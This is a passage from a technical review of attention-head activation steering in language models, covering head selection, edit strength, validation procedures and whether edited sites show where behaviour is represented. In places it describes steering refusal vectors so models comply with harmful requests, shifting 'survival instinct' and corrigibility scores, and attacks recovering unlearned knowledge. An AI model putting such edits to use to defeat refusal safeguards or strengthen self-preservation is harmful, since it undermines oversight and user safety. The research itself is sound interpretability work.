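The simplest approach ranks every head in one list and edits the top K, regardless of layer. ITI, REAL and LocUS choose heads this way. This approach can combine useful heads from distant layers, but it needs scores that are comparable across layers.

Another approach steers a fixed share of the heads in each chosen layer. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) applies it to obfuscated code, where meaningless names and useless statements hide what a program does. Program analysis marks the tokens that affect the output. In each steered layer, the method selects roughly the quarter of heads that already attend most to those tokens, and increases that attention. It steers only a band of late layers, fixed in advance, to leave earlier processing unchanged. Obfuscation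 reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions about program output from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering raised it to 77.4%. These results support the method as a whole but give little evidence on whether a quarter is the right share.

Selecting a fixed share of heads from each layer requires ranking heads only within their own layer, so scores from different layers never need to be compared. However, a share of one quarter always selects seven heads from a layer of 28, even if ten are useful or none are.

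The remaining approach chooses layers first and then looks for heads inside them.

### Style Modulation Heads

Izawa and colleagues use an extreme form of the layer-first approach, with only three heads in a single layer. They call these Style Modulation Heads because the heads mainly change persona and style and have little effect on factual content. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Compute a difference-of-means persona vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP sublayer, averaging over the tokens of each response.
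2. Compare the vectors from different layers by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the persona's direction changes gradually at first, turns sharply after one attention layer and then stays nearly constant.
3. Confirm the layer by steering. Add each sublayer's own vector to its output, one sublayer at a time, at a strength of 2.5 and with prompts that suppress the persona.
4. In the chosen layer, score each head by s_i = (W_O,i v_i) · v, where v_i is the persona vector of the head's output and v is the persona vector of the whole attention output. Keep the heads whose scores stand out.

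The sharp turn came after layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering confirmed both layers, except that for hallucination in Qwen, the effective layer was 19. Steering MLP outputs had little effect anywhere. Across all the personas, heads 3, 5 and 28 scored highest in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 scored highest in Llama.

The contributions W_O,i v_i add up to v, so the scores in a layer add up to ‖v‖². Dividing s_i by ‖v‖² gives head i's share of the layer's persona vector, which is negative when the head's contribution has a negative component along v.

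The steering test in step 3 uses one strength for every sublayer, but the vectors it multiplies can differ in length, so a layer with a longer vector receives a larger edit. Layers 20 and 14 may stand out partly for that reason. Testing every layer with an edit of equal size would show whether they do.

Intervening on a single layer may also be too restrictive for other behaviours. In the comparison by Tallini and colleagues, LocUS beat this method in seven of nine cases. They attribute the method's weaker results to its restriction to one layer and to its published range of strengths. A wider range might have fixed the second problem.

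### Making layers comparable

The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, and activations inside the layers can also differ in size. If every activation in a layer were c times as large, a difference-of-means vector would be c times as long and the score in step 4 would be c² times as large, even though the behaviour had not changed. Ranking all heads by that score would therefore favour layers with large activations.

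Suppose the two classes differ on average by 0.6 in a head of layer 8, where the standard deviation is 0.5, and by 3 in a head of layer 26, where the standard deviation is 6. The raw difference is larger in layer 26, but the head in layer 8 separates the classes much better because its difference is 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 in layer 26.

Dividing each score by its layer's total is a poor fix for a global ranking, because the shares in every layer add up to 1, even in layers where the difference between the classes is pure noise. The shares are suitable for choosing heads after a separate test has chosen the layer, as Izawa and colleagues do. Probe accuracy, AUC, cosine similarity and explained variance don't depend on activation size, so they need no further scaling. Patching effects are also comparable without scaling, because they are measured in the model's output.

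The strength also needs to be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues scale the strength α by each head's standard deviation, so α = 15 means a shift of 15 standard deviations in every head. For edits to the residual stream, one can state the edit's length as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer.

### Where the selected layers fall

Results for one model are a poor guide to another. For example, Li and colleagues found most of the information about truthfulness in the early and middle layers of LLaMA-7B, but Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering When Necessary* that the best heads in Llama-2-7B-chat are spread fairly evenly across all layers. Both studies used the same kind of probe on the same benchmark, and the two models have the same number of layers and heads. One remaining difference is the models' training, so fine-tuning for chat may have moved or spread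 the information.

| Study | Model | Behaviour | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Truthfulness | Mostly early and middle |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | Truthfulness | Spread across all layers |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Using context or memory | 5 and 11–16 of 32 |
| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Personas | 20 of 28, or 19 for hallucination |
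| Izawa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Personas | 14 of 32 |

Zhan and colleagues used REAL to rank whole layers on knowledge conflicts, where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Steering should make the model answer from the passage or from memory, whichever is required. The researchers edited the seven highest-ranked layers, which were layers 11 to 16, with AUCs of at least 0.988, and layer 5, with an AUC of 0.894.

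SpARE, an earlier method, edits only layers 13 to 16. Zhan and colleagues built their steering vectors in the same way but edited seven layers, which improved accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on four measures. The standard deviations were 0.5 to 1.6 points, so the gains are small but consistent. They may come simply from editing more layers, since the comparison has no control with three extra layers chosen at random.

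The AUCs also need checking. Layer 6 scored 0.888, above the stated cut-off of 88%, but isn't in the edited set. Layer 20 scored 0.148, far too low to be chance on hundreds of validation examples. A ranking by AUC alone would put this layer last, although its classifier separated the two classes quite well. It had the labels reversed, which suggests a problem in training it.

For four other behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, Zhan and colleagues turned head scores into layer scores. A layer's score is m + f − mf, where m is the average AUC of its heads and f is the fraction of its heads that are among the model's top 5%. A layer with m = 0.55 and f = 0.25 therefore scores 0.66, higher than a layer with m = 0.60 and f = 0, which scores 0.60. They then steered either the five highest-ranked layers or the five lowest-ranked. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that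 shows the behaviour, at strengths of −1 and +1.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Top five layers, −1 and +1 | Lowest five layers, −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 49.2 | 47.8, 50.6 | 48.6, 49.3 |
| Hallucination | 50.4 | 48.6, 54.6 | 50.7, 49.0 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 50.8 | 46.5, 53.2 | 50.1, 51.6 |
| Survival instinct | 53.4 | 32.2, 61.8 | 35.5, 49.0 |

Intervening on the five highest-ranked layers moved every behaviour in the intended direction. Intervening on the five lowest-ranked layers had weaker effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But three of the four effects are small even for the highest-ranked layers, and each test used only about 50 questions. Five random layers would also have been a better baseline than the lowest-ranked five, which are easy to beat.

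### Reading a vector in one layer and adding it in another

The heads that produce a useful vector may be in different layers from the best place to add it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives two cases of this using function vectors, which carry a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt.

To find the heads, Shih and colleagues gave the model ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that the task was unclear. They patched in each head's average output from prompts with correct examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They then summed the projected average outputs of the best heads and used separate prompts to choose the layer and strength.

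For turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, the best heads in Qwen2.5-7B were in layers 16, 17 and 18, but the vector was injected at layer 7 with a strength of 15. For English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector came from one head in layer 13 and was injected at layer 8 with a strength of 10.

An early edit can affect more of the network, because the residual stream carries an added vector forward. In a further test on several tasks, Shih and colleagues added each vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. This removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came at or after layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. The effect evidently depended on the vector remaining in the stream for later layers to use.

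The edits were also very large. At the layer where it was inserted, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled examples in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to the length of that difference, it lost almost all of its effect. A multiplier that looks moderate can therefore be extreme for the layer where it is applied.

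Someone using a fixed vector should run separate searches for the layers that supply it and the layer where it is added. Moving the vector to that layer means multiplying it by W_O,i and then adding the result to the residual stream.

### How many heads to edit

The original evidence for editing only a few heads is ITI's result in LLaMA-7B. Editing 48 selected heads scored 42.3% on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, compared with 35.4% for editing all 1,024. The difference in multiple-choice accuracy was much smaller, at 28.8% to 28.3%. Each version used its own best strength, 20 for the selected heads and 5 for all heads, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same strength for both.

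Zhan and colleagues varied the number of heads steered in Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 28.5% on multiple choice without steering. ITI's score rose from 27.3% with one head to 31.4% with ten, then fell to 25.2% with 100 and 17.8% with all 1,024. The peak is probably broad, since ITI scored 32.8% with 48 heads in the main experiment. REAL tolerated more heads, and the table gives its accuracy with equal strength for every head and with strength scaled by each head's AUC.

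| Heads edited | REAL, equal strength | REAL, scaled strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 20 | 39.8 | 39.7 |
| 30 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 48 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 29.1 | 35.6 |
| 200 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| 1,024 | 17.8 | 31.4 |

The best score came with 30 heads, but a difference of one or two points is within the sampling error for a test of about 400 questions. Anything from 5 to 50 heads worked reasonably well. With all heads at equal strength, REAL and ITI both scored 17.8%, as expected, because the ranking no longer matters.

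Scaling by AUC helped most when the set of heads was large. This could be because it puts more of the edit into better heads, but it also makes the whole edit smaller, which could explain the benefit too. The scaling is a weak form of selection because an uninformative head, with an AUC of about 0.5, still receives at least half the full strength.

The best number of heads also depends on what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues found that truthfulness kept rising and informativeness fell as they increased either the number of heads or the strength. The product of truthfulness and informativeness was highest with 18 heads at a strength of 60, but multiple-choice accuracy was higher with larger edits. Their strengths are not comparable with those of ITI, because their method edits only when its probes indicate that the answer is going wrong, and it scales the edit by how wrong the answer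 seems.

### Trading number against strength

The size of a combined edit depends on how the heads' vectors line up. Suppose K heads each add a vector of length αℓ to the residual stream. The sum has length αℓK if the vectors all point the same way, and αℓ√K if they are at right angles to one another. Vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Doubling the number of heads therefore usually means dividing α by between 1.4 and 2 to keep the edit the same size.

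In the comparison by Li and colleagues above, α√K was 139 for the selected heads and 160 for all heads. If the heads' vectors were equally long and mostly unrelated, the two edits were similar in size, and the selected heads did better because of where the edit was made. In the sweep by Zhan and colleagues, the strength seems to have stayed at 15 throughout. Going from 48 heads to 1,024 would then have made the edit between 4.6 and 21 times as large. The fall to 17.8% may have happened because the edit was too strong, so it doesn't show that editing all heads is bad in itself.

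Strength can also hide or exaggerate differences between rankings. With 48 heads and equal strength for each, REAL's heads scored 35.3% at ITI's best strength of 10, almost the same as ITI's heads. At a strength of 20, REAL's heads led by 12 points.

LocUS adjusts the strength automatically. For each version of an edit, Tallini and colleagues add up the lengths of its steering vectors, measured in the residual stream. If the vectors of ordinary steering at every layer have a total length of 100 and those of the selected heads have a total length of 8, they multiply the selected heads' vectors by 100/8 = 12.5. In formula form, the multiplier is

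Σ_i ‖s_i‖ (baseline) / Σ_j ‖s_j‖ (new edit).

They then try several overall strengths for each version. When they select heads without restricting the vectors to word directions, the multiplier is between 9 and 25, so a few heads receive very strong edits.

This allows a comparison of selected heads with all heads, using only vectors restricted to word directions. In five of the nine tests, the total vector length was no greater for the selected heads than for all heads. In the table, size is the total length relative to steering every layer at a strength of 1, and lower scores are better.

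| Behaviour and model | All heads: size, score, perplexity | Selected heads: size, score, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 3, 3.6, 8.5 | 1, 2.0, 8.2 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek-7B | 1, 8.0, 11.4 | 0.75, 2.6, 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 3.7, 10.2 | 0.75, 2.0, 14.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5, 36.9, 8.7 | 1.5, 11.9, 13.6 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 4, 58.6, 7.4 | 4, 52.0, 8.7 |

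In all five tests, editing the selected heads changed the behaviour more than editing all heads, so the advantage doesn't depend on a larger edit. But it also made ordinary text harder for the model to predict in four of the five. Toxicity in Mistral was the only test where the selected heads clearly did better on both measures.

Tallini and colleagues describe their matching as a heuristic. Adding up lengths does not account for whether vectors in the same layer reinforce or cancel each other. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles change the stream by about 1.4, not 2. It would be more accurate to add up the vectors within each layer and divide the length of that sum by the typical length of the stream at that layer.

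The number of sites and the strength are best tuned together, as in GCM's grid of shares of heads and strengths, because tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination.

### A procedure for checking the choice

1. **Separate the prompts.** Use one set to rank heads and build vectors, another to choose the number and strength, and a third for the final test. Shih and colleagues used 45, 32 and 64 prompts for these purposes. The final set should include prompts of a different kind, since GCM's success rates fell on new datasets.
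2. **Compare with random heads from the same layers.** If the chosen set has one head in layer 12 and two in layer 14, each random set should too. Give each random head its own steering vector and rescale the set to the same total size. If the chosen heads were no better than random ones, they would beat all of 19 random sets only 5% of the time.
3. **Compare with all heads.** Test them at the same total size and also at their own best strength, because the size that suits a few heads may not suit all of them.
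4. **Try other vectors of the same length.** In the Llama test by Shih and colleagues, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, three other vectors built from activations worked at least as well as the intended one, including a vector for a different task. A random vector was much weaker.
5. **Read the output, and have people or a judge model rate its coherence.** Perplexity can miss serious damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity worsened about equally when they amplified or suppressed a persona, while coherence collapsed much sooner under amplification. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only after coherence had.
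6. **Measure general capability.** Include tasks with long generated answers, such as school mathematics problems, as well as multiple-choice questions.
7. **Repeat the selection on resampled data.** Resample whole questions, so that answers to the same question stay together, and count how often each head is selected. If the list keeps changing but steering works equally well every time, many heads are probably interchangeable.

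### A worked example

Suppose someone wants a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads, to write more formally. They use attribution patching to shortlist heads and real patching to measure the effects below. They repeat the ranking on 20 resampled datasets and count how often each head is in the top six. The last column gives the length of each head's steering vector in the residual stream. All the numbers in this example are invented.

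| Head | Patching effect | Times in top six | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, head 3 | 0.62 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Layer 14, head 7 | 0.55 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Layer 14, head 1 | 0.41 | 19 | 0.6 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | 0.30 | 17 | 0.5 |
| Layer 20, head 2 | 0.22 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Layer 9, head 4 | 0.21 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | 0.19 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Layer 11, head 0 | 0.18 | 8 | 0.9 |

Only the first four heads are stable. Choosing a single layer first would probably select layer 14 and miss the strongest head. Taking a quarter of the heads in every layer would select 96 heads. Ranking by vector length would put the head in layer 20 first, although its effect is only about a third of the strongest head's.

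The next step is to compare sets of heads of different sizes on validation prompts, with α scaling the vectors in each set to a total length of 12. The vectors for the four best heads have a combined length of 3, so α = 12/3 = 4. For all 384 heads, the combined length is 120, so α = 0.1.

| Heads edited | α | Formal replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 1% |
| Top 2 | 6.3 | 58% | 12% |
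| Top 4 | 4.0 | 71% | 3% |
| Top 8 | 1.7 | 69% | 3% |
| 4 random heads, average of 19 sets | varies | 34% | 4% |
| All 384 | 0.1 | 52% | 1% |

Four heads do about as well as eight, and the four unstable heads add nothing. Raising α to 6 for the four heads gives 74% formal replies but 14% incoherent ones, so α stays at 4. Intervening on all heads works better at α = 0.2, with 63% formal replies and 3% incoherent ones.

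On 200 new prompts, editing the four heads produces 66% formal replies, compared with 41% for the best random set and 60% for all heads at α = 0.2. The ranking is clearly better than random selection. Its advantage over editing all heads is less certain, because the six-point difference has a standard error of nearly five points. About 1,000 prompts would be enough to confirm a difference of that size. If general capability is also unharmed, the provisional choice is to edit the outputs of head 3 in layer 12, head 5 in layer 13 and heads 1 and 7 in layer 14, at every generated token, with α = 4.

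If the person edited cached values instead, and the model had a group size of 4, the list would become KV head 0 in layer 12, KV head 1 in layer 13, and KV heads 0 and 1 in layer 14. That edit would affect 16 query heads instead of four, so it would need new vectors, a new strength and new checks.

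## What the chosen sites show about where behaviour is represented

If editing four heads reliably makes a model write more formally, those heads are effective sites for controlling formality. But the model doesn't necessarily represent formality there. Editing other heads might work just as well, and the model may not rely on any of these four when it writes formally without an edit.

### Four different claims

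Papers on attention heads often run together four claims that need different experiments.

| Claim | Supporting experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The head carries information about the behaviour | A probe predicts the behaviour from the head's output on new examples | Whether the model uses the information |
| The behaviour needs the head | Ablating the head weakens the behaviour more than ablating random heads does | Whether the ablation caused general damage |
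| Editing the head is enough to change the behaviour | Patching or steering only that head changes the behaviour | Whether other heads would work as well |
| The model represents the behaviour there | No single experiment: it takes all of the above, plus a comparison with other sites | How many other sites to compare |

Tallini and colleagues found that many heads carried information about a property, but only a few wrote it strongly into the residual stream. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model towards a task even when the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations, does not reveal that task.

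A reasonable standard for the fourth claim is that the head's output normally varies with the behaviour, that this variation causes most of the change in behaviour, and that similar edits elsewhere affect the behaviour much less. Many studies skip the comparison with other sites. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that an effective edit is necessary but not sufficient for localisation, because edits elsewhere may work equally well.

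### The case for localisation

Intervening on a small set of heads often steers a model well. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method, GCM, usually reached an 80% success rate with at most 5% of heads, and Izawa and colleagues edited only three heads per model.

Random heads usually do worse than chosen ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. They used ITI's usual steering vectors to compare the 16 heads with the best probes to 16 random sets of 16 heads each. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

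Location can also be more stable than direction. When Stoehr and colleagues refitted steering vectors in GPT2-XL, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the places where they changed the length of the activations were more consistent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that the layers where patching best transferred a task overlapped with those where function vectors steered best. But the reported bands are 7 to 15 layers wide, so some overlap would be easy to get.

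### Routing and writing in the evidence study

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, tests need and control separately. Each prompt to Pythia-410M contains 200 symbols, a mixture of B and C, followed by 50 copies of A. Going from 50 Bs to 150 shifts the model's preference between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful", by an amount Δ. Neither answer is correct. The study gives each set of heads two scores:

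- removal = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|
- match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

Here Γ is the shift caused by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count. A score of 1 means that ablation removes the whole effect, or that patching reproduces it exactly.

The study also patched routing (the attention weights) and writing (the values and the output projection) separately. The last two columns give these results for representative heads.

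| Order of symbols | Heads chosen | Removal | Match | Match, writing only | Match, routing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Random sets of heads from the same layers scored no more than 0.08 on either measure. The evidence that the chosen heads matter for this narrow behaviour is strong. In three of the four orders, these heads act mainly through what they write, but routing matters slightly more when the Cs come first.

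The design may favour writing, because all the prompts have the same length and changing the counts changes which symbols occupy certain positions. A head that attended equally to every position would receive different values without changing its attention. Prompts in which the relevant text appears at different positions might give a different split.

The effects also depend on position. Editing the same heads only at the symbols, instead of at the final position of the prompt, gave removal scores of at most 0.06 and match scores within 0.006 of zero. Li and colleagues had chosen the heads for their effect at the final position, so other heads may well matter at earlier positions. The chosen heads seem to be one step in a longer process, collecting information that earlier layers have already put into the values.

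### What transfer shows

If a head represents something general, it should matter on other tasks too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ablating the eight heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy on written reports only about half as much as ablating eight heads chosen on the reports. Both tasks also used yes/no answers, so the shared heads may produce the answer rather than process the evidence, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

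Eight heads chosen for one symbol order did not transfer reliably to the others, where their match scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. With the heads held fixed, only 6% of 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words reached both 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for match. A general representation of the balance of evidence shouldn't depend so much on symbol order or the answer words.

Transfer can also be too broad. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) ranked the 384 heads of the video model V-JEPA by how much accuracy fell on average when random quarters of the heads were missing. The top 96 heads for recognising actions and the top 96 for recognising objects shared 57 heads, against 24 expected by chance. Heads like these support many abilities, so their importance to one task is weak evidence of what they represent.

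Yang and colleagues also found that ablating a set of heads with short attention distances did more damage than ablating the same number of top-ranked heads. Rankings of individual heads can therefore miss joint effects in video models as well as in language models.

### Hase and colleagues on editing facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where a causal method locates it. They studied MLP layers in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, so the results don't directly concern attention heads. They made two measurements for each of 652 facts that the model knew.

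1. **Where the fact seems to be.** Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original MLP activations, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns.
2. **Where editing works.** ROME, an editing method, makes a rank-one change to one layer's MLP weights to replace the fact with a false one. Hase and colleagues tried this at nine layers and measured how far the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

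At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. It should have been positive if tracing located the right place to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, which may exaggerate the result. But Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods, as well as edits that erased or strengthened facts. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, and it explained only about 3% even when they made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible.

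An edit to one layer may be able to override what other layers add to the residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Attention heads write to the same stream, so a similar argument should apply to them.

### Later replies

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism for the mismatch. Patching part of an activation can work by switching on a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They link this effect to rank-one fact editing.

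For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the feature, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second can affect the output but is always 0 without intervention. Replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) changes nothing. Patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1), which changes the output. The patch succeeds by changing the second entry, which the model never used to represent the feature.

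Patching or rescaling a head's whole output avoids this problem because neither can switch on the second entry in this example, whereas a trained steering vector can.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation does help if the method finds the right mechanism. They edited facts about athletes in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Choosing components by their effect on the output, through causal tracing or attribution patching, often worked no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues then edited only the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport, which they identified by a rapid rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next.

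Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions and were harder to undo. After retraining on the correct answers for half of the edited athletes, models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts about the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. However, the relearning test was informative on only one of the tasks. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, most choices of components performed about equally.

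Probes found a better place to edit than causal tracing did, which is the reverse of the usual result for steering heads. Guo and colleagues explain that methods based on the output favour the components that extract a fact and format the answer. Editing those components leaves the fact in the model, where another prompt can reach it. Attribution patching could similarly favour attention heads that carry out these late steps.

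In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose which weights would store new knowledge, so they knew where it was. They trained details of 1,200 invented people into OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the output but mostly missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could bring the details back. When the correct weights were supplied, even a simple gradient method erased the details robustly.

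This is good evidence that location can matter, but a random scatter of weights is unlike anything a model would learn by itself. Boglioni and colleagues also point out that comparing two localisation methods only shows whether they agree.

The replies don't overturn the original finding. Location seems to matter little for changing a model's output, but much more for removing stored knowledge. Steering heads is closer to the first case, because it aims to change the output and doesn't change the weights.

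### Random heads with better vectors

Wang and Veitch tested this on heads. They suspected that the randomly chosen heads had failed because their vectors were poor, since a head whose outputs barely differ between true and false answers gives a noisy difference of means. So they trained the edits to make truthful answers more likely than false ones.

Training edits at the 16 heads ITI selected worked about as well as training the output projections of the whole model. Random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full training, none of which had high probe accuracy. If the same share held throughout the model, more than 200 of its 1,024 heads would each work alone, though 24 is a small sample.

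Some of this is unsurprising, because training an edit only requires finding one useful direction in the 128-dimensional space that a head can write to. Each edit's strength also depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so an edit at one head could use information from the other 31.

The result is strong evidence that successfully editing a head's output does not show what the head represents. If the output hardly changes between true and false answers, it is hard to say that the head represents the difference, however well a trained vector works there. The result is weaker evidence that ITI's heads are no different from other heads, because the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

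Other results support this. ITI and REAL choose almost entirely different heads, yet editing either set can improve truthfulness. In GCM's experiments, editing every head worked as well as editing a few on some tasks. Nwadike and colleagues' failed attempts to steer a model on number puzzles are weaker evidence. Even reversing the steering direction made no consistent difference, so the edits probably had too little effect to show where the behaviour is represented.

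Mechanisms may be more concentrated in some tasks than in others. Shih and colleagues studied two tasks, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, in which a model tracks a changing state. In both, an edit to one or two dimensions could change the state. For Q8, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect on the next state. For D8, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting a route of four connections removed 68.7%.

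### Different refusal vectors, one circuit

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) help explain why different edits can have the same result. They added refusal vectors to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to make the models either refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and scored every connection between components after the steered layer, using a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over ten steering strengths.

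About 10% of these connections recovered 85% of the steering effect when everything else stayed at its unsteered activations. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it.

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues repeated this with vectors from three methods: difference of means, training on example responses, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

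Cheng and colleagues next blocked parts of the difference-of-means vector's effect. To freeze attention, for example, they ran the model at each token without steering, stored its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. The table gives the average loss of steering performance over three models and two sets of prompts.

| Part frozen or blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
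| Attention weights in every layer | 8.8% | 3–15% |
| Values in every layer | 64.0% | 47–96% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.0% | 17–86% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2% | 23–76% |

Refusal steering therefore works mainly through values and MLPs, and hardly at all by redirecting attention. This fits most of the results in the evidence study, but it isn't a general rule, because Torop and colleagues steered several behaviours through queries alone, which can only redirect attention.

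The shared circuit suggests that many vectors can feed into the same later steps, so the site of an edit may be weak evidence of where the model produces the behaviour. But all the vectors in this study were applied at the same layer of each model, and the circuit describes how steering spreads, not how the model refuses without it. Future work could steer ITI's and REAL's heads in one model and check whether the edits lead to the same circuit.

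### Tracing a KV group's effect to its query heads

GQA adds another ambiguity. A probe on shared keys or values shows what information is available to the whole KV group, but not which query heads use it. If editing a KV head changes a behaviour, the change may come from one query head, several, or several whose effects partly cancel. Restoring the query heads one at a time can distinguish these cases.

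1. Fix the prompt and response, and measure the behaviour with and without the KV edit. Call the difference E.
2. Keep the edit, but give query head i a private copy of the original keys and values. Measure how much of E disappears, and call this R_i.
3. Do the reverse: leave the keys and values unedited for every query head except head i. Call the resulting effect S_i.
4. Repeat for each query head in the group.

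If R_i and S_i are both close to E for one head and close to zero for the others, the effect comes mainly from that head. If several heads have a large S_i but a small R_i, they probably duplicate one another. If several have a large R_i but a small S_i, the effect depends on them acting together.

In the toy group from earlier, adding 1 to both shared values changed the residual stream by (1, 0). Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first entry, so E = 1. Restoring the first head changes the effect to −1, so R_1 = 2. Restoring the third head raises the effect to 2, so R_3 = −1. Restoring either of the other heads leaves the effect unchanged. The first head's effect is therefore twice the group's, and the third head cancels half of it.

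The test takes 2r + 2 runs per prompt, or 10 for Llama-3.1-8B and 34 for Llama-3.1-405B. Testing every combination of query heads would take 16 runs for a group of four but 65,536 for a group of 16, so for large groups it makes sense to test only pairs that seem to interact. The KV heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 that Venkatesh found important would be good candidates for this test.

### Evidence from larger models

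Almost all of this evidence comes from language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-J, and Wang and Veitch used one 7B model. The largest models tested were 4B in the evidence study, 8B in the refusal study and 14B in GCM.

There is little evidence from models with 70 billion parameters or more. V-Steer worked in Llama-3.1-70B, but Zeng and colleagues ran their random-head and all-head controls only in the 8B model. The comparison of attribution patching with real patching in Llama-3.1-70B didn't test steering. Just below that size, LocUS beat steering at every layer in a 67B DeepSeek model.

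Localisation could become easier or harder as models grow. Llama-3.1-70B has five times as many query heads as the 8B model, so it has more room for both specialised and duplicate heads. Each head can write to 1/64 of the residual stream's dimensions, compared with 1/32 in the 8B model, so a trained edit at a random head might be less likely to reach a useful direction. Repeating Wang and Veitch's experiment at 70B would test this.
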